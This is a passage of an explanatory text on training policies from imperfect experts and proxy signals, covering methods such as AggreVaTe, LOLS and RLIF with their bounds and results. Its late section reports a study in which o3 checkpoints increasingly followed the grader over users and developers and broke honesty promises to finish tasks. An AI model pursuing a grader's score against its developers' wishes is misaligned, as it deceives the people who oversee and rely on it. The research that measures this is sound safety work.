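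Accuracy can be a poor guide to how well this works. Suppose a decoder always recognises nine of ten goals but always mistakes the tenth for the ninth. It is 90% accurate, but the planner can never tell those two goals apart, so it goes to the wrong place in a tenth of all episodes, however long they last. If there are only two goals and the decoder always swaps them, it is 0% accurate but still perfectly usable, because the planner can use the confusion matrix to correct the swap.

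Kim and colleagues prove that the planner's total extra cost stays bounded if every two rows of the matrix differ, and grows in proportion to time if any two are identical. If the decoder produces an output at every step, the expected number of steps spent heading for a wrong goal is at most

$$U_{\text{id}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{e^{\Gamma_{ij}}-1},\qquad \Gamma_{ij}=-\log\min_{0\le s\le 1}\sum_m C_{im}^{1-s}C_{jm}^{s}$$

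where $K$ is the number of goals and $\Gamma_{ij}$ measures how quickly repeated outputs distinguish goals $i$ and $j$. With two goals and a decoder that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 4 steps. At 60% it is about 48.

The team compared two decoders on one person's EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. Both were right on 20 of 57 validation trials (35.1%), but $U_{\text{id}}$ was 99 for the first and 170 for the second. In simulated reaching with held-out recordings, their extra costs were 11.3 and 108.8, respectively. The pattern of errors may not explain all of this difference, because the first decoder was also more accurate on the held-out recordings (48.3% against 34.7%). A cleaner test used five artificial decoders that were all exactly 50% accurate, and their extra costs still ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. Among real decoders that relied on the same kind of signal,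 accuracy alone was mostly enough to judge how useful a decoder was.

The method still needs calibration trials with known goals. If people produce different brain activity when they choose their own goals, the confusion matrix will be wrong. The theory also assumes that the decoder's errors are independent from one step to the next.

### Practical tests

Engineers can look for a wrong expert signal in several ways:

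- **Results in use.** Give users tasks with known goals and compare success, time and effort across policies trained on different labels.
- **Users' corrections.** Record where users undo an action, steer back or take over, and check whether the policy was following its labels there.
- **Two oracles.** Train the same learner on the same recordings with two different labelling rules, and examine the situations in which the resulting policies disagree.

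A correction doesn't always mean the policy was wrong. In *Q-OIL*, the final policies often preferred different actions from those chosen by the people who had corrected them during training, although both usually succeeded. The policies and the people may have been using different methods, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

The test with two oracles doesn't require knowing the intention. With squared error and unlimited data, the difference between the two policies is

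$$\hat{\pi}_1(o)-\hat{\pi}_2(o)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_1^*(s)-w(s)\mid o\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_2^*(s)-w(s)\mid o\big]$$

Comparing the oracles cancels the intention $w$, but it also cancels any error they share. For example, if a user steers around an obstacle, ReFIT's rule and the position-error vector are wrong in the same direction, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

### Trying actions the expert would not choose

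If engineers can measure results, a learner can use them to improve on its expert. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, propose a method called AggreVaTe. They point out that DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, even near a cliff. A policy that drove over the edge might even match the expert very well afterwards, since there would be nothing left to do but go straight on. AggreVaTe instead collects the cost of each action:

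1. The learner acts until a randomly chosen moment.
2. It tries an action, which may be one the expert would not choose.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the task.
4. The program records the total cost $\hat{Q}$ from the tried action onwards.

The next policy is the one with the lowest estimated cost over all the situations collected so far:

$$\hat{\pi}_{n+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i}\hat{Q}_i\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)$$

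Each trial tests only one action, so a regression model can estimate the costs of the others. With enough data in each round, the best policy found satisfies

$$J(\hat{\pi})\le J(\pi^*)+T\,(\epsilon_{\text{class}}+\epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. Here $J$ is total cost over $T$ steps, $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ is the average regret, and $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the extra cost of the best available policy's choices. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) measures $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ relative to the expert's own choices. It can then be negative if an available policy chooses better than the expert, in which case the bound can promise a learner that beats the expert. DAgger is the special case in which the cost is the distance from the expert's action. The expert's cost is then zero, so by that measure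 no policy can do better.

AggreVaTe scores each action by what happens when the expert finishes the task, which can mislead the learner. In one example from Ross and Bagnell, the expert can drive a short, narrow road between cliffs, while the learner can manage only a longer, safer road. The narrow road scores well because the expert does the rest of the driving, so the learner may choose it and fall.

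A poor expert can make a good action look bad. Suppose the town road takes 30 minutes and the motorway takes 16, but the expert always misses the motorway exit and needs 40. AggreVaTe will choose the town road because it judges each road by the expert's time. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) lets the learner finish some of the trials. If the learner takes the exit and finishes half of them, the motorway averages 28 minutes and becomes the better choice.

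Their method, LOLS, lets the expert finish with probability $\beta$ and the learner otherwise. Its guarantee is

$$\beta\big[J(\bar{\pi})-J(\pi^*)\big]+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[J(\bar{\pi})-\min_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\,Q^{\bar{\pi}}(s_t,\pi)\Big]\le T\,\delta_N$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is a random choice among the policies from all $N$ rounds. The first bracket is the learner's shortfall compared with the expert, the second is what it could still gain by changing its decisions at step $t$ alone, and $\delta_N$ is the average error in choosing low-cost actions. If $\delta_N$ is small, the learner either roughly matches the expert and has little to gain from any single change, or is already much better than the expert. In the worst case, however, the number of updates needed to reach a policy that no single change can improve grows exponentially with $T$.

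Chang and colleagues tested this on a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The table gives the percentage of words the program linked correctly. The learner always started the sentence. The worst expert chose arbitrary legal actions.

| Quality of expert | Expert finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
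| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Letting either the expert or the learned policy finish barely hurts performance when the expert is good and helps a lot when the expert is bad. But these experiments had correct analyses to measure errors against, and their expert was a program that could finish a sentence thousands of times. The method would be harder to use with human drivers, because few would agree to finish thousands of strange journeys.

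### Treating a takeover as a bad result

A supervisor's takeover is a cruder measure of results, but it takes less effort to provide. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, then trains the policy by reinforcement learning. The supervisor's actions don't have to be good. For example, a safety driver who brakes hard shows that something has gone wrong, even if braking hard is a poor way to drive.

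In the simulations, the supervisor used one policy to act and a separate, often much better, estimate of value to decide when to intervene. The table shows results with the weakest expert in each task, scaled so that a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Expert | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | about 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
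| One-legged hopper | about 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |
| Rotating a pen | about 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |

Much of the improvement came from the supervisor's judgement about when to intervene. Random takeovers worked much less well, and results also got worse when the team made the value estimate less accurate. Their bound on the learner's shortfall from optimal performance reflects this:

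$$\min\big\{V^*-V^{\text{judge}},\;V^*-V^{\text{expert}}\big\}+\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term depends on the better of two policies, the one the supervisor uses as a standard and the one they act with. In the second term, $\delta$ is the size of mistake the supervisor tolerates, $\epsilon$ is how often the learner's actions differ from those of the two policies, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a real person supervising, a robot arm learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes.

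Avoiding takeovers is not the same as doing the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a supervisor who stopped a spacecraft only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground. Their own method, RIFT, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)$$

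where $\phi$ is the probability of a takeover, $\pi_0$ is an earlier policy, such as a clone, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the new policy should resemble it. The earlier policy was far from optimal, but it contained useful information about the task, and the combination learned to land.

Real supervisors also behave differently from the ones in Luo and colleagues' simulations. In *Q-OIL*, four people supervised simulated robots, and RLIF failed to learn within the practice allowed. Because people often take over late, the step just before the takeover may not be the one at fault. The success with the peg involved a different task and a different amount of practice, so the two results don't contradict each other.

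*Q-OIL* adds a bonus to the actions people take during interventions, on top of the reward for completing the task. A second value estimate leaves out the bonus, so the learner isn't rewarded for getting into trouble and being rescued. The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. With a two-armed robot, the method put a bottle into a backpack pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for a combination of cloning and reinforcement learning. On a pouring task, it succeeded in 70% of attempts instead of 30%, but each method had only ten attempts.

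### Imitating people where they are consistent

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, vary the amount of imitation from one situation to another. If $\mu_h(s)$ is the person's average action in situation $s$ and $\sigma_h(s)$ is how much their actions vary, the policy has to satisfy

$$\|\pi(s)-\mu_h(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_h(s)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is. The policy maximises the reward for completing the task within that limit. It stays close to what people do where they act consistently, and relies more on trial and error where they hesitate or vary.

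One task was to hang a decorative knot on a small hook, which people found difficult. The method reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour of training, whereas HG-DAgger's rate fell to 40% as poor interventions accumulated. The robot also inserted a USB plug faster than its human operators did.

An operator can be consistent without being skilled. One who always approaches the hook from a bad angle would put a tight limit around the wrong action. ADVISOR has a similar weakness because it relies on whatever it can predict.

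The learner in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) switches between an expert's recordings and its own experience, depending on which currently seems more useful. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard method without an expert, so that figure measures how much the recordings helped, not how far the learner outperformed the expert.

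### The measure of success is also a proxy

All these methods rely less on the expert and more on a measure of results, which can also be wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' work, a classifier judged whether the robot had succeeded. They note that such a classifier can be 95% precise on recorded data and still make many mistakes in use, so their operators corrected its judgements during training.

Language models trained by reinforcement learning often get their reward from a *grader*, an automated process that scores their work. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the intended result behaves exactly like one that pursues a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tells these models apart by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

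They train one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. For the second copy, they swap the preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the first style, the difference

$$R(\text{grader prefers it})-R(\text{users prefer it})$$

is positive when the model follows the grader over the users. The documents have to put the two in conflict. When they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that others shared it. As a check, the team deliberately trained models to please the grader, users or developers, and the method identified the right party in each case.

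The team then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more on average, although the strength of the trend varied. Behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
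|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's, so the later version mostly acted against what it had learned its developers wanted. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results show that more training on a measure of success can strengthen a model's pursuit of the measure itself, though not that every model trained with a grader will behave this way.

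Adding a second signal to the reward doesn't remove this problem, because the model can learn to satisfy both. So engineers need to keep some evidence out of training if they want to use it as a check.

### When two imperfect signals are better than one

Two imperfect signals are most useful when their errors differ. Suppose both signals equal the intention plus an error that averages to zero. If the errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the average of the two signals has an error variance of

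$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Independent errors halve the variance, while identical errors leave it unchanged. Constant errors in opposite directions can cancel as well.

If one signal is much worse than the other, it should get less weight. Suppose the two signals have independent errors with variances of 1 and 9. A plain average has an error variance of 2.5, which is worse than using the better signal alone. Giving the better signal 90% of the weight reduces the variance to 0.9. To set the weights, engineers need some cases in which they know the intended behaviour.

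Signals can also complement each other without being averaged. In the spacecraft example, the takeovers ruled out dangerous descents, and the earlier policy already tended to land. Pronovost and colleagues also tried an earlier policy trained only on the takeover signal. That policy succeeded nearly half the time, but RIFT hardly changed its performance because the policy added no information to the takeovers.

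Agreement between two signals is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an expert and a grader each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they are wrong on about 1% of the questions where they agree. But if they are both wrong on 8% of all questions, perhaps because the same people wrote the examples and the grading rules, they are wrong on about 8% of the questions where they agree.
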